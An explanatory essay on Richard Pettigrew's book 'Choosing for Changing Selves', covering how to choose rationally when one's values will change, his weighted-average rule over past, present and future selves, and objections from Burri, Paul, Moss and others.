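# Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves: rational choice when your values will change

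## The problem of changing values and three answers Pettigrew rejects

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Oxford University Press, 2019), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is about how to choose rationally when one's values change over a lifetime. Theories of rational choice usually start from what a person believes and wants. They offer little help to someone who wants one thing now and expects to want another later, especially when the choice itself will cause the change. Pettigrew proposes that such a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves, where a "self" is the person at one time, with the values they hold then.

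In the July draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) traces the book to a decision he had struggled with for over a decade: whether to adopt a child. Parenthood would leave him less time with friends, which counts against it by his present values. But he had watched friends become parents, and for some of them time with the child had come to matter more than time with friends, though they liked their friends no less. If the same happened to him, his new values would suit a parent's life better than his present ones do. He did not know which set of values he should use to decide.

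Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has been offered jobs as a police officer and as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and the police job very little, so with her present values the conservation job would suit her and the police job would frustrate her. She also knows that people tend to take on the values of their workplace, and that as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity much more. Pettigrew stipulates that the police job would then fit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job fits her present ones. Such a change is realistic; in a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards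 those of the society they join.

Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, has lost that desire completely and now wants to study particle physics; on the same day friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Fernando can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities, though he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. (In the printed book, as Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes it, he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets.)

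### What expected utility theory leaves open

Economists and philosophers mostly work with expected utility theory. It has two ingredients. A credence is how confident a person is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the person's credence that it will come about if they take that option:

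V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U(a & s)

Here *a* is the option, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, and P(s‖a) is the person's credence in *s* on the supposition that they do *a*. A rational person picks an option with the highest V.

Pettigrew gives the example of a learner driver, four weeks from the test, who is deciding whether to practise. The learner's credence in passing is 0.8 with practice and 0.4 without. Passing after practice has utility 8, failing after practice 1, passing without practice 10 and failing without practice 2. Practising therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and not practising 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so the learner should practise. Utilities are measured relative to a chosen zero and unit, as temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility and adding one changes the expected utilities to 14.2 and 11.4, and the learner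 should still practise.

Leaving uncertainty aside, suppose Aneri's present self assigns a utility of 7 to the conservation job and 4 to the police job, while the self she would become in the police would assign 3 to conservation and 8 to the police. She should choose conservation by the first set of utilities and the police by the second, but the formula takes only one utility function, U.

It may seem obvious that she should use the utilities she has at the time of the decision. The philosopher Sarah Moss raised a version of this view as an objection to Pettigrew. According to the objection, a person's present utilities cover everything they care about now, including how much they care about satisfying their later values. If so, there is no further problem to solve.

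Whether the objection succeeds depends on what utilities are. On the constructivist reading of the theory, preferences among options come first. If they are orderly enough, a mathematical result called a representation theorem guarantees that some set of credences and utilities would generate them, and a person's utilities are only a way of summarizing those preferences. Any concern Aneri has for her future self then shows up in her preferences, and so in her utilities. Pettigrew accepts that the objection succeeds on this reading. But he is a realist, who thinks credences and utilities are states of mind that come first and give rise to preferences. He holds this view because people seem to deliberate in that order. New evidence changes what they believe, a new experience may change what they value, and their preferences adjust afterwards. He also wants a theory that people can use while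 they are still making up their minds.

As a realist, Pettigrew can distinguish local utility from decision-making utility. A local utility is the utility that one self assigns to an outcome, like the 7 and the 4 of Aneri's present self. Her decision-making utility is the one she should use in choosing, and it may draw on the local utilities of several selves. The book's question is how it should draw on them. The distinction does not prove that other selves deserve any weight. Someone could accept it and still hold that decision-making utility should equal present local utility, but that is one answer among several and needs an argument.

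### Values that only seem to change

One answer is to deny that values change at all. Pettigrew calls this the Unchanging Utility Solution, and it gets some cases right. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more by the end of it. He should ask for chocolate, and his values on the two days don't conflict, because he wants the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavour that provides it has changed. Similarly, someone might prefer £10 on Monday and $10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved, while wanting purchasing power throughout. The idea also explains the mistake made by Pettigrew's brother, who saw no point in learning to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

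To cover Aneri's case, a defender has to find something she values both before and after her training. The best candidate is getting what she endorses at the time. This may look like a cheat, since endorsing is close to valuing and what she endorses changes. Pettigrew thinks the defender can answer this objection because the idea gives a definite way to evaluate a life, by measuring how well each moment satisfies the preferences held at that moment and adding up the results.

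His first objection is the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will badly want to have written one, but she will care little for the writing itself and nothing for a half-finished book. Other writers have told her that the desire fades once the book exists. She will therefore never get what she wants while she wants it, so the method counts the project as worthless. Yet working towards what one values most hardly seems irrational. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction at the time matters could accept the verdict, but they would have to call Chinara irrational, and Pettigrew needs only the modest claim that she is not. A defender could instead let every self score the whole life and not just its own moment. Pettigrew does not object to that version, which admits that local utilities change and amounts to his own theory with equal weights.

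The other objection is that the method lets people give up their values too easily. On the numbers above, ignoring the first frustrating months of training, the method implies that Aneri should join the police because 8 is greater than 7. This would hold however much her values had to change and however small the gain. Pettigrew doubts that someone so ready to swap their values for ones that are easier to satisfy really holds them. He does not want present values alone to determine the choice either, since people would then be stuck with whatever they happened to care about first.

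Krister Bykvist's earlier work faces a similar difficulty. Pettigrew took his title from Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which he describes as the closest to what he is trying to do. Bykvist imagines a person who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He concludes that what counts is how one feels about a life while leading it, and that how one would have felt about a life one never led is irrelevant. His companion paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), assigns numbers to such cases, positive for a life the person favours and negative for one they dislike. If married, the person gives marriage −2 and single life 0; if single, they give marriage 8 and single life 6. Bykvist considers only the numbers for the life actually led, −2 for marriage and 6 for single life, so single life is good for this person and marriage is not.

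Bykvist also considers a case where the married scores are 0 for marriage and −2 for single life. The person then prefers marriage whichever life they lead, yet they are neutral about marriage when married and positively favour single life when single. Bykvist therefore gives up the principle that preferences between two lives determine which is better for the person. His test also seems to favour the police career for Aneri, so Pettigrew's worry about trading values too easily carries over, although what is good for a person is a narrower question than what it is rational to choose. The 2007 paper also assumes that a person's attitudes stay fixed throughout any one life, which sets aside the conflicts between earlier and later selves that are the whole difficulty for Blandine and Fernando.

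### Deferring to the values one wishes one had

A person who does not want to be bound by their present values might still be guided by their present view of what those values ought to be. Pettigrew finds a similar idea in the work of Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones, and suggested that big decisions may need separate treatment. A blog post on her work from Oxford University Press (2021) explains why, using her term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires that a person reasons from. A big decision alters that base in a crucial and irreversible way, so anyone who weighs the pros and cons beforehand does so from a mindset that the choice is about to change.

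Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He had a child, became boring too, and was happy. She thinks we need second-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, to make sense of the story. In Pettigrew's version, the Utility of Utility Solution, these preferences decide what to choose. Suppose a man now prefers to remain child-free but would like to be someone who preferred parenthood. According to this solution, he should adopt a child. Pettigrew also describes Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. Giang knows that spending time with her would gradually change him. It seems right that he should see more of her. This answer is attractive because it lets people outgrow their values in a direction they have chosen.

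Second-order preferences can change along with the values. The man in the story disapproved beforehand of the person he would become, but approved afterwards, so it is unclear which of these second-order preferences he should have consulted. Appealing to third-order preferences raises the same question again and starts a regress. Ullmann-Margalit saw the difficulty herself. Her note on the case ends with the questions "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?", which read more like a statement of Pettigrew's problem than a solution to it.

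Pettigrew also denies that second-order preferences have any automatic authority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they enjoyed Handel has two conflicting attitudes, and could resolve the conflict by changing their taste or dropping the wish. He compares them to a person who believes that the temperature is below 15°C and disbelieves that it is below 30°C. That person must revise one of these attitudes, but logic does not determine which. Reflection may reveal a real fault in someone's preferences, such as circularity. Where there is no such fault, he sees no neutral standard by which the values a person wishes for would be better than the ones they have.

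Strohmaier (2021), in his review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls Pettigrew's objections to the rejected answers serious but suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than three pages, especially as they return in chapter 14. That complaint is fair for the second objection, which will not persuade a reader who believes that higher-order preferences express who a person really is. The comparison with beliefs about temperature gives that reader little reason to think otherwise. The first objection still shows that the answer is incomplete, whatever one thinks of higher-order preferences.

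### One correct set of values

The most ambitious of the three answers is that there is one correct utility function, and that people whose values seem to change are changing their opinions about what it is. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution and names Ralph Wedgwood as a defender of something like it. On this view, a person's utility for an outcome is an average of the objective utilities it might have, weighted by the person's credence in each. Suppose Blandine once had credence 0.9 that a life in music is worth 10 and credence 0.1 that it is worth 2. Her utility for it was 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If her credence in the higher figure has since dropped to 0.2, her utility is now 3.6. New parents often describe their change this way, saying they have learned how much family matters.

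If this were right, it would cover every case and turn a conflict of values into a difference of opinion. When deciding whether to take an umbrella, people do not agonise over whether to use their past, present or future credences about rain, and Pettigrew spends most of a long chapter explaining why.

One explanation is the Reflection Principle, on which a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who thinks it equally likely that tomorrow they will be 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 65% confident today. But someone who has just swallowed magic mushrooms, and knows they will soon feel sure that they are floating in outer space, should not start believing it now. So perhaps the principle holds only when the later credences are rational and arise by a rational process. An objectivist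 could then tell Fernando that the shift in his opinions is irrational, so he should ignore his retired self and commit the money to charity. But wanting to leave money to one's children doesn't seem irrational. The portraits in the printed book make a better example.

Even the restricted principle fails for Fernando's partner, Franklin, who must choose between giving to health or education charities. He favours health now but knows that he will favour education by the time he retires. Neither view is irrational, and changing from one to the other need not be irrational, yet he seems under no obligation to adopt the later view today. Pettigrew concludes that a person should treat their other selves' credences as evidence, and that how much they should adjust their own view in response depends on the case.

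Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people judge a series of hypotheses from the same evidence. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and who is wrong varies unpredictably, so each person is right 90% of the time. Suppose one of them judges a hypothesis true and then finds that a randomly chosen colleague disagrees. They may be in the majority and have picked the one dissenter, which has probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Or they may be the dissenter, in which case any colleague would disagree, and that also has probability 0.1. These are equally likely, so their confidence should fall from 90% to 50%. If the colleague had agreed, it should have risen to 100%. Once a person has taken account of their other selves' credences in this way, their present credences are the right ones to use.

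Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, as a scratched finger is better than the destruction of the world. But objectivism requires much more than this, including facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether physics is better than playing in a band, and how large each difference is. Pettigrew finds this extremely implausible. He relies more on these examples than on argument, so a committed objectivist may not be persuaded. A more cautious objectivist could allow a range of correct utility functions, a possibility that Pettigrew leaves until his last chapter. But a range wide enough to be believable might well include both of Aneri's rankings, and so wouldn't settle which one she should use.

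If no single set of values is correct, credences and utilities call for different treatment. Pettigrew imagines someone deciding on behalf of a group whose members share utilities but have different credences. The decider hears everyone's credences, revises their own and acts on the result. This wrongs nobody, because all of them were after the truth. But if the members have different utilities, and none of them is mistaken, a decider who listens to them all and then acts on their own utilities treats the others unfairly. Pettigrew thinks the same holds among the selves of one person. Fernando may rely on his present credences, but his retired self has a claim to have its utilities given some weight in the decision.

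## A weighted average of the utilities of all one's selves

If the other selves have a claim on the decision, a person needs a way to combine what they all want. Pettigrew sees this as the problem a committee or an electorate faces. He compares a person to a corporation made up of their selves, with the present self as chief executive until the next self takes over.

Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities directly rather than combining their rankings of the options, because rankings leave out how strongly each self cares. Suppose one person's three selves give one option utilities of 10, 4 and 7 and another option 1, 5 and 3. A different person's three selves give the first option 5, 1 and 6 and the second 4, 10 and 4. The rankings are the same for both people, with two selves preferring the first option and one preferring the second. But the average favours the first option by 7 to 3 for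 one person and the second option by 6 to 4 for the other. As a realist about utilities, Pettigrew thinks these numbers are available to use.

### The decision rule

He calls his theory the Aggregate Utility Solution. It tells a person to choose an option with the highest value of V:

V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × [α₁U₁(a & s) + α₂U₂(a & s) + … + αₙUₙ(a & s)]

P(s‖a) is the person's present credence, as in the ordinary formula. A state *s* now includes how the person's values develop as well as what happens around them. U₁ to Uₙ are the local utilities of the person's successive selves in that state, all measured on one scale. Each α is the weight, from 0 to 1, given to one self. The weights sum to 1 within each state but may differ between states. The part in square brackets is the decision-making utility. If a person's values never change, all the U's are equal and the formula gives the same answer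 as the ordinary one.

Pettigrew gives Aneri's present self a utility of 3 for police work and 5 for conservation. If she joins the police, her future self will give police work 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same, so her future self will still give it 5. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, conservation scores 5 whatever α is, and police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α. Police work therefore scores higher when α < 5/7. It scores 6.5 if she weights the two selves equally, but only 4.4 if she gives her present self a weight of 0.8.

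Her future police self would give conservation only 1, but the calculation doesn't use this number, because each self scores only the life that the person actually leads in that state. The rule therefore ignores whether someone will be glad of their choice or regret it. Pettigrew defends this with an example about two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets sorbet. On the second, the pill makes them hate sorbet and hate chocolate slightly less, and they get chocolate. The diner will wish they had chocolate on the first menu and be glad they have it on the second, yet the first is plainly better.

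The same feature explains what is wrong with the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait. But if she waited, she would value the child she conceived later just as highly. Her future utilities are therefore equal, and her present self's preference for waiting decides the choice.

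The formula averages utilities but uses only present credences, which already take account of the other selves' credences as evidence.

### Why an average?

One could combine the utilities by taking their median, or by multiplying them and taking a root. Pettigrew argues instead for linear pooling, a weighted arithmetic average. His argument rests on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, that a compromise should not lie further from people's attitudes than it needs to.

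Omar gives going to the cinema 3 and playing darts 6. Pepijn gives them 8 and 9, and Quentin 6 and 3. Someone proposes 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts as the group's utilities. This is a poor compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three of them. If each pair of numbers is a point on a graph, moving from the first proposal to the second reduces the distance to Omar from about 5.8 to 3.6, to Pepijn from 8.2 to 5.4 and to Quentin from 2 to 1. The second proposal lies inside the triangle formed by the three friends' points, and the points of that triangle are exactly their weighted averages. (The weights here are 1/12 for Omar, 1/8 for Pepijn and 19/24 for Quentin.)

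A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that for any compromise outside the triangle, some other compromise is closer to everyone, while any change to a compromise inside it takes it further from at least one person. The same holds for any number of people, or selves, and any number of outcomes.

The argument assumes that the right measure is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, or one that ranks distances in the same way. Pettigrew derives this from five conditions. The condition most responsible for singling out Euclidean distance applies to two people who rank a pair of outcomes the same way. If one of them swaps the utilities of the two outcomes, so that they now disagree about the ranking, the distance between them must increase. This is plausible but not obvious, and the result depends on it. Suppose one self gives two outcomes utilities of 0 and 0, and another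 gives them 10 and 10. If distance were the sum of the differences, a compromise of 10 and 0 would be 10 away from each self. No compromise could be closer to both, even though this one is not a weighted average of their utilities.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine the weights. Giving the present self a weight of 1 and every other self 0 also produces a weighted average, so the theorem does not refute those who think only present values count. To refute them, Pettigrew needs his point about fairness. He also acknowledges that the argument applies to credences as much as to utilities, so it cannot explain why he averages only utilities.

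### How finely to describe the outcomes

The theory's advice can depend on how much detail a person includes in describing the outcomes. Pettigrew first illustrates this problem with two people, Maura and Noni, who could stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would give a biopic of the president 3 and a political drama set in the city −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind of film they like, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. They agree about going only because they have opposite tastes and opposite beliefs. If they treat seeing the film as a single outcome, the average of their utilities is 1 and they should go. If they distinguish the two kinds of film, the average is −1 for either kind and they should stay at home.

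His example for a single person is whether to adopt a child called Sophie. He now assigns a utility of 2 to adopting her, whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and 1 to not adopting. If he adopts, he will learn more about her, and his tastes will change with his beliefs. After five years he will be 75% confident that she has one of the two temperaments, and he will value that one at 6 and the other at −10, so the expected utility of adopting will still be 2. By the tenth year his beliefs and tastes will have changed again, with the same result. Adopting therefore scores 2 against 1 on a coarse description, which leaves out Sophie's temperament. On a fine description, which specifies it, and with equal weights for the three selves, the draft reports a score of 0 against 1, so he should not adopt.

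The figure of 0 appears to be a mistake. The draft's calculation assigns a total probability of 1/3 to outcomes in which he has become certain of Sophie's temperament but is wrong. If his later beliefs are rational responses to evidence, as the example assumes, those outcomes should have probability 0, so adopting scores 2 on both descriptions. The general problem remains, because a person's past and present selves can differ as Maura and Noni do.

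Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Further detail then changes nobody's utilities, so it cannot change the advice. This removes the inconsistency, but it requires the decision-maker to anticipate what matters to selves they have not yet become, which is hard.

### What a person owes their past selves

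With few exceptions, Pettigrew does not think that rationality dictates the weights, and he describes the exceptions as closer to moral requirements. In the second half of the book, he offers considerations a person might use to set the weights. These considerations share an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that people have reason to care more about the selves to whom they are more strongly connected.

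The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide anything on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, who is deciding whether to go to university and leans slightly against it. Her grandmother, who has just died, did hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. She wanted Roshni to go to university, though she never said so. It would be perfectly reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance.

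Pettigrew thinks Roshni may even be obliged to take her grandmother's wishes into account. Under his Beneficiary Principle, anyone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by others must give some weight to those people's preferences. The obligation is stronger if the sacrifice was larger or if the person sought the benefit. It does not arise if the benefit was unjust, as when parents buy their daughter advantages in a society full of class discrimination. People also cannot create obligations by doing favours in the hope of a return, because Pettigrew counts those favours as investments, not sacrifices.

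The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a group in which the power to make decisions passes from one member to the next. Whoever holds it ought to consider the others, even if they have done nothing for that member, and a person's selves are in much the same position.

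Pettigrew extends the argument from Roshni to one's own past selves with the example of Blandine, a musician who became a physicist. Her earlier selves stayed at home to practise and study while their friends went out, and without that work she would not have a place to study physics. So her present self owes their musical ambitions some weight. One might object that Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves, like the grandmother, kept their values until they ceased to exist. This reply will persuade only readers who are prepared to treat a person's selves as separate parties.

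His definition of sacrifice causes a further difficulty. If the young Blandine studied in order to support herself as a musician, she was investing in her own project, and the principle does not apply. It does apply if she studied so that her later self would be free to choose, but then it is less clear why she should have a say in what that later self chooses.

A more general objection is that the present self should act as a trustee for the other selves, not as their delegate. A delegate does what the people they represent want, while a trustee uses their own judgement in looking after people. As a trustee, Blandine could take account of all her selves without giving any weight to a wish she no longer has. The comparison with a chief executive does not help Pettigrew, since shareholders usually expect an executive to exercise judgement. He could reply that people defer to a trustee who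 knows better, and that on his view the present self knows no better than the other selves what is valuable. That would be a reason not to privilege present values, but it would not show that an abandoned wish still counts.

### Future selves and psychological connectedness

Most people would rather have good things sooner than later. Pettigrew points out that the risk of dying before they can enjoy them explains little of this preference. If it were the whole explanation, someone who prefers one block of chocolate today to two in a week would need to think they had a 50% chance of dying within the week. Parfit explains the preference by psychological connectedness, the degree to which two selves share memories, beliefs, values and other mental states. People usually have less in common with their more distant future selves, so they have reason to care less about them, much as they care less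 about strangers than about friends.

Pettigrew adds that similarity of values should count in particular when setting the weights. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign against the oppression or learn to like it. If they campaign, conditions will improve and every self will assign the result a utility of 5. If they adapt, their past and present selves will assign the result 2 and their future self 12. With equal weights, adapting averages about 5.3 against 5 for campaigning, so adapting wins, which Pettigrew finds intolerable. If the future self's values are so different that it gets a weight of only 0.2, adapting averages 4 and campaigning wins.

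Pettigrew thinks that Fernando should bind himself to give to charity because his retired self's values are far from his present ones. Fernando's retired self cannot get its way simply by wanting the money more intensely. The more extreme its utilities become, the further they are from his present ones and the less weight they receive. Pettigrew says that the two effects balance out, but this requires the weight to fall fast enough. If the retired self's utility doubles, its weight has to fall by roughly half or more, and the idea of similarity doesn't guarantee that.

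The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2018, in work Pettigrew discusses at length, that discounting by connectedness is irrational. A person loses many short-term memories over the next hour, so on Parfit's view they should discount steeply over that hour. They should hardly discount at all over an hour that is a year away, because those memories will be gone by then. But when the year has passed, they will discount steeply over that same hour. So a year ahead they may prefer two blocks of chocolate at the end of the hour to one at the start, and then change their mind when the hour arrives.

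Anyone who changes their mind like this is open to exploitation. Pettigrew imagines a friend with spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning Pettigrew pays a little to have *Hamilton*, and in the afternoon he pays a little more to switch. He ends up with a ticket he could have had for nothing. The same can happen to anyone who always gives most weight to their present self, since a different self is present each day. Fixed and equal weights would prevent this, but a person would then have to give a barely recognisable self from decades away as much weight as their present self, and might feel alienated from their own decisions.

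Pettigrew accepts that such people are exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. They would lose money if someone made them a particular series of offers, which they have no reason to expect. Having changeable preferences is not the same as choosing a worse option, and no fixed set of preferences would do better in every situation. For example, if he had preferred *In the Heights* all day and had no chance to switch, he would have chosen badly by his actual morning preferences.

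Pettigrew recognises that a similar defence fails for credences that break the laws of probability, because there is always an alternative set of credences that would do better on average over the bets a person might face, however the world turns out. But that comparison needs a single utility function to measure how well the bets go, and someone whose values change does not have one. This reply is largely convincing, though the morning and afternoon selves agree that the money was wasted. They can often avoid the loss, because someone who foresees the afternoon's change of mind has no reason to pay in the morning.

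### Fernando and Fernanda

The main complaint in Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* is that the theory may not help people much with their decisions if so many weights are permissible. Rationality requires only that Fernando's weights sum to 1, and he can find weights that favour charity and others that favour keeping the money. Once he has decided, he can check that some set of weights would support his choice. Burri grants that this is useful quality control, but it comes too late to guide him.

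The advice about connectedness favours charity, but Burri doubts that it does so for the right reason. She imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. Fernanda now wants to spend 10% of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that once she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. Pettigrew's reasoning implies that she should bind herself to buy the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better.

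The theory can accommodate this, since Pettigrew does not claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. He suggests that a self with impermissible values, such as one who has come to approve of oppression, might get no weight. But a taste for portraits is permissible, so Fernanda would need a further principle that ranks permissible values. Burri thinks the problem is that the theory could absorb such a principle so easily, because the principle, rather than the theory, would then determine what Fernanda should choose.

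Burri's objection is right about Fernando and Fernanda. Similarity of values always favours the present self, so it cannot explain why both of them should give to charity. The theory is more useful to Aneri, who learns that she should join the police only if her future self deserves more than two sevenths of the weight, though she still has to judge whether it does. Burri still recommends the book to people facing such decisions, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

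## Whether we can know and compare what future selves will value

Pettigrew's rule needs a utility for every self in every state of the world, all on one scale. These utilities are hard to find for many important choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often cannot know what being a parent is worth to them until they are parents. Even someone who knew what each of their selves would prefer would have to compare how strongly those selves care.

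### Experiences that teach and change

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they value. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. However much she reads about the physics of colour, she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. People who taste Vegemite for the first time also learn something new, though it hardly changes their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul's main example of an experience that transforms people in both ways is becoming a parent.

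Pettigrew wrote his book to deal with personal transformation, but epistemic transformation raises a separate problem. To calculate the expected utility of applying to adopt a child, he needs to know his utility for being a parent. That depends partly on what it is like to love a particular child and be responsible for them, which he may not be able to find out beforehand. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes this as a hole in the model where the value of the experience would normally go. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it is not rational to base a decision to have a child, or to remain childless, on what one thinks having a child would be like.

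Paul's objection is about how people deliberate. Someone who takes an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would might still pick the option with the highest expected utility. Their choice counts as rational under a theory that evaluates only choices, and Paul's objection doesn't affect such a theory. But Pettigrew wants people to deliberate with his theory, so he has to answer her. Paul sometimes hints at the stronger claim that a person's utility for parenthood isn't even determined before they choose. Pettigrew replies that her examples support only the claim that people don't know this utility beforehand. If utility were simply pleasure, for instance, there could already be a fact about how much pleasure parenthood would bring someone, even if they had no way to discover it.

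Other philosophers deny that people are so ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answered that Harman may already have had a similar enough experience to know what it was like, in which case becoming a parent did not transform her in this way. Amy Kind thinks the obstacle is a lack of imagination, and that a sufficiently imaginative person could work up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly also blames imagination, which tends to miss details, such as that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. These replies are less convincing for someone who has never been able to see or hear. Pettigrew does not rely on them, and accepts that some people cannot know in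 advance what parenthood is like.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul wants to keep expected utility theory. She proposes that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the experience is like. For example, some people love durian and others hate it, so someone who has never tried the fruit cannot know whether they will enjoy it. But they can know how much they value finding out, and Paul thinks they should decide on that basis, without considering whether the taste will be pleasant.

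Pettigrew points out that redescribing the choice leaves the outcomes the same, because the only way to discover what durian tastes like is to eat it. Paul changes the utilities instead, by counting only the value of discovery. But a person deciding whether to have a child also cares about moral considerations and their long-term goals, and may know how much these matter to them. If they have to leave something out, Pettigrew sees no reason to keep only the value of discovery. They could just as well count only moral value, or leave out only what the experience is like, which is the one thing they don't know.

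This objection seems decisive against the proposal as a complete method. *Choosing to be changed* similarly objects that someone who relied on discovery alone would overlook their practical identity and moral reasons. Discovery can still be one consideration among several, but that leaves the gap Paul identified.

### Being uncertain about one's own utilities

Pettigrew replies that people who do not know what they will value can assign credences to the possibilities, and several other philosophers have defended the same view. Expected utility theory already deals with uncertainty about the outside world, such as whether an adoption agency will accept an application, and he sees no reason why it should not treat uncertainty about a person's own values in the same way. Someone who does not know how much they would value parenthood can distinguish states in which they value it greatly, moderately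 or very little, and assign a credence to each.

Suppose that 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10, and that Pettigrew sets his credences to match. If he is certain that his application would succeed, the expected utility of applying is:

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If he assigned 0 to remaining child-free, he should not apply, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively. He still doesn't know what parenthood is like, but for the calculation he needs to know only how much he might value it.

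Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution uses the same device, since its states include the utilities of possible future selves. His own theory therefore fails if the device does. If the three figures described his future self, while his present self valued parenthood at 2 and each self had half the weight, adopting would score 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.6.

Paul allows that people can form such credences but objects to basing a life-changing decision on them. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream can remember both flavours and imagine eating each. A prospective parent who relies on statistics has to consult other people's reactions instead. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, Paul thinks this makes the choice inauthentic, because the person no longer makes it from their first-person perspective. They would be alienated from their decision, and their future would depend on "Big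 Data or Big Morality". She does not have this worry about trivial choices, such as whether to try Vegemite or Marmite. She also does not ignore other people's reports altogether, and *Transformative Choice* (2015), her long reply to critics, discusses how people ordinarily combine testimony with introspection.

Pettigrew answers that using other people's values as evidence about one's own is different from deferring to them. A prospective parent who studies the statistics is trying to find out what they themselves would value. Someone who follows the majority on a moral question, because they cannot decide or lack the courage to follow their conscience, is deferring to others without trying to find out what they themselves think.

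Pettigrew is right about what the statistics are for. Relying on them might still make a person feel alienated, a problem he takes seriously elsewhere, when he considers giving distant selves equal weight. But Paul's proposal has the same drawback, because people who followed it would have to ignore most of what they care about. Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book in the *Philosophical Review* in 2022.

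### Whether such credences are good enough to act on

Sarah Moss objects to the statistics for a different reason. She argues that credences can be knowledge, just as beliefs can. Suppose one person is 60% confident that a coin will land heads because they know how it is biased. Another is equally confident because an expert gave them that figure, but the expert made it up. Both have good reason for their confidence, and the figure is correct, but only the first knows that heads is 60% likely.

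Moss thinks that statistics often do not provide this kind of knowledge because each person belongs to many groups. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but we cannot infer from this how likely a particular 35-year-old man is to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her argument with childbirth. Suppose that half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one does not know that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, Pettigrew cannot rule out that the figures for all parents differ from those for adoptive parents, gay fathers or people with a support network like his.

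According to Moss, a credence can provide a reason for a choice only if it is knowledge. Someone who knows only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 90% should base their decision on that range. Suppose that taking an umbrella is best if the chance is 90% and leaving it is best if the chance is 40%. A liberal rule permits any option that is best somewhere in the range, so they may do either. A conservative rule permits only options that are best throughout the range, and neither option is.

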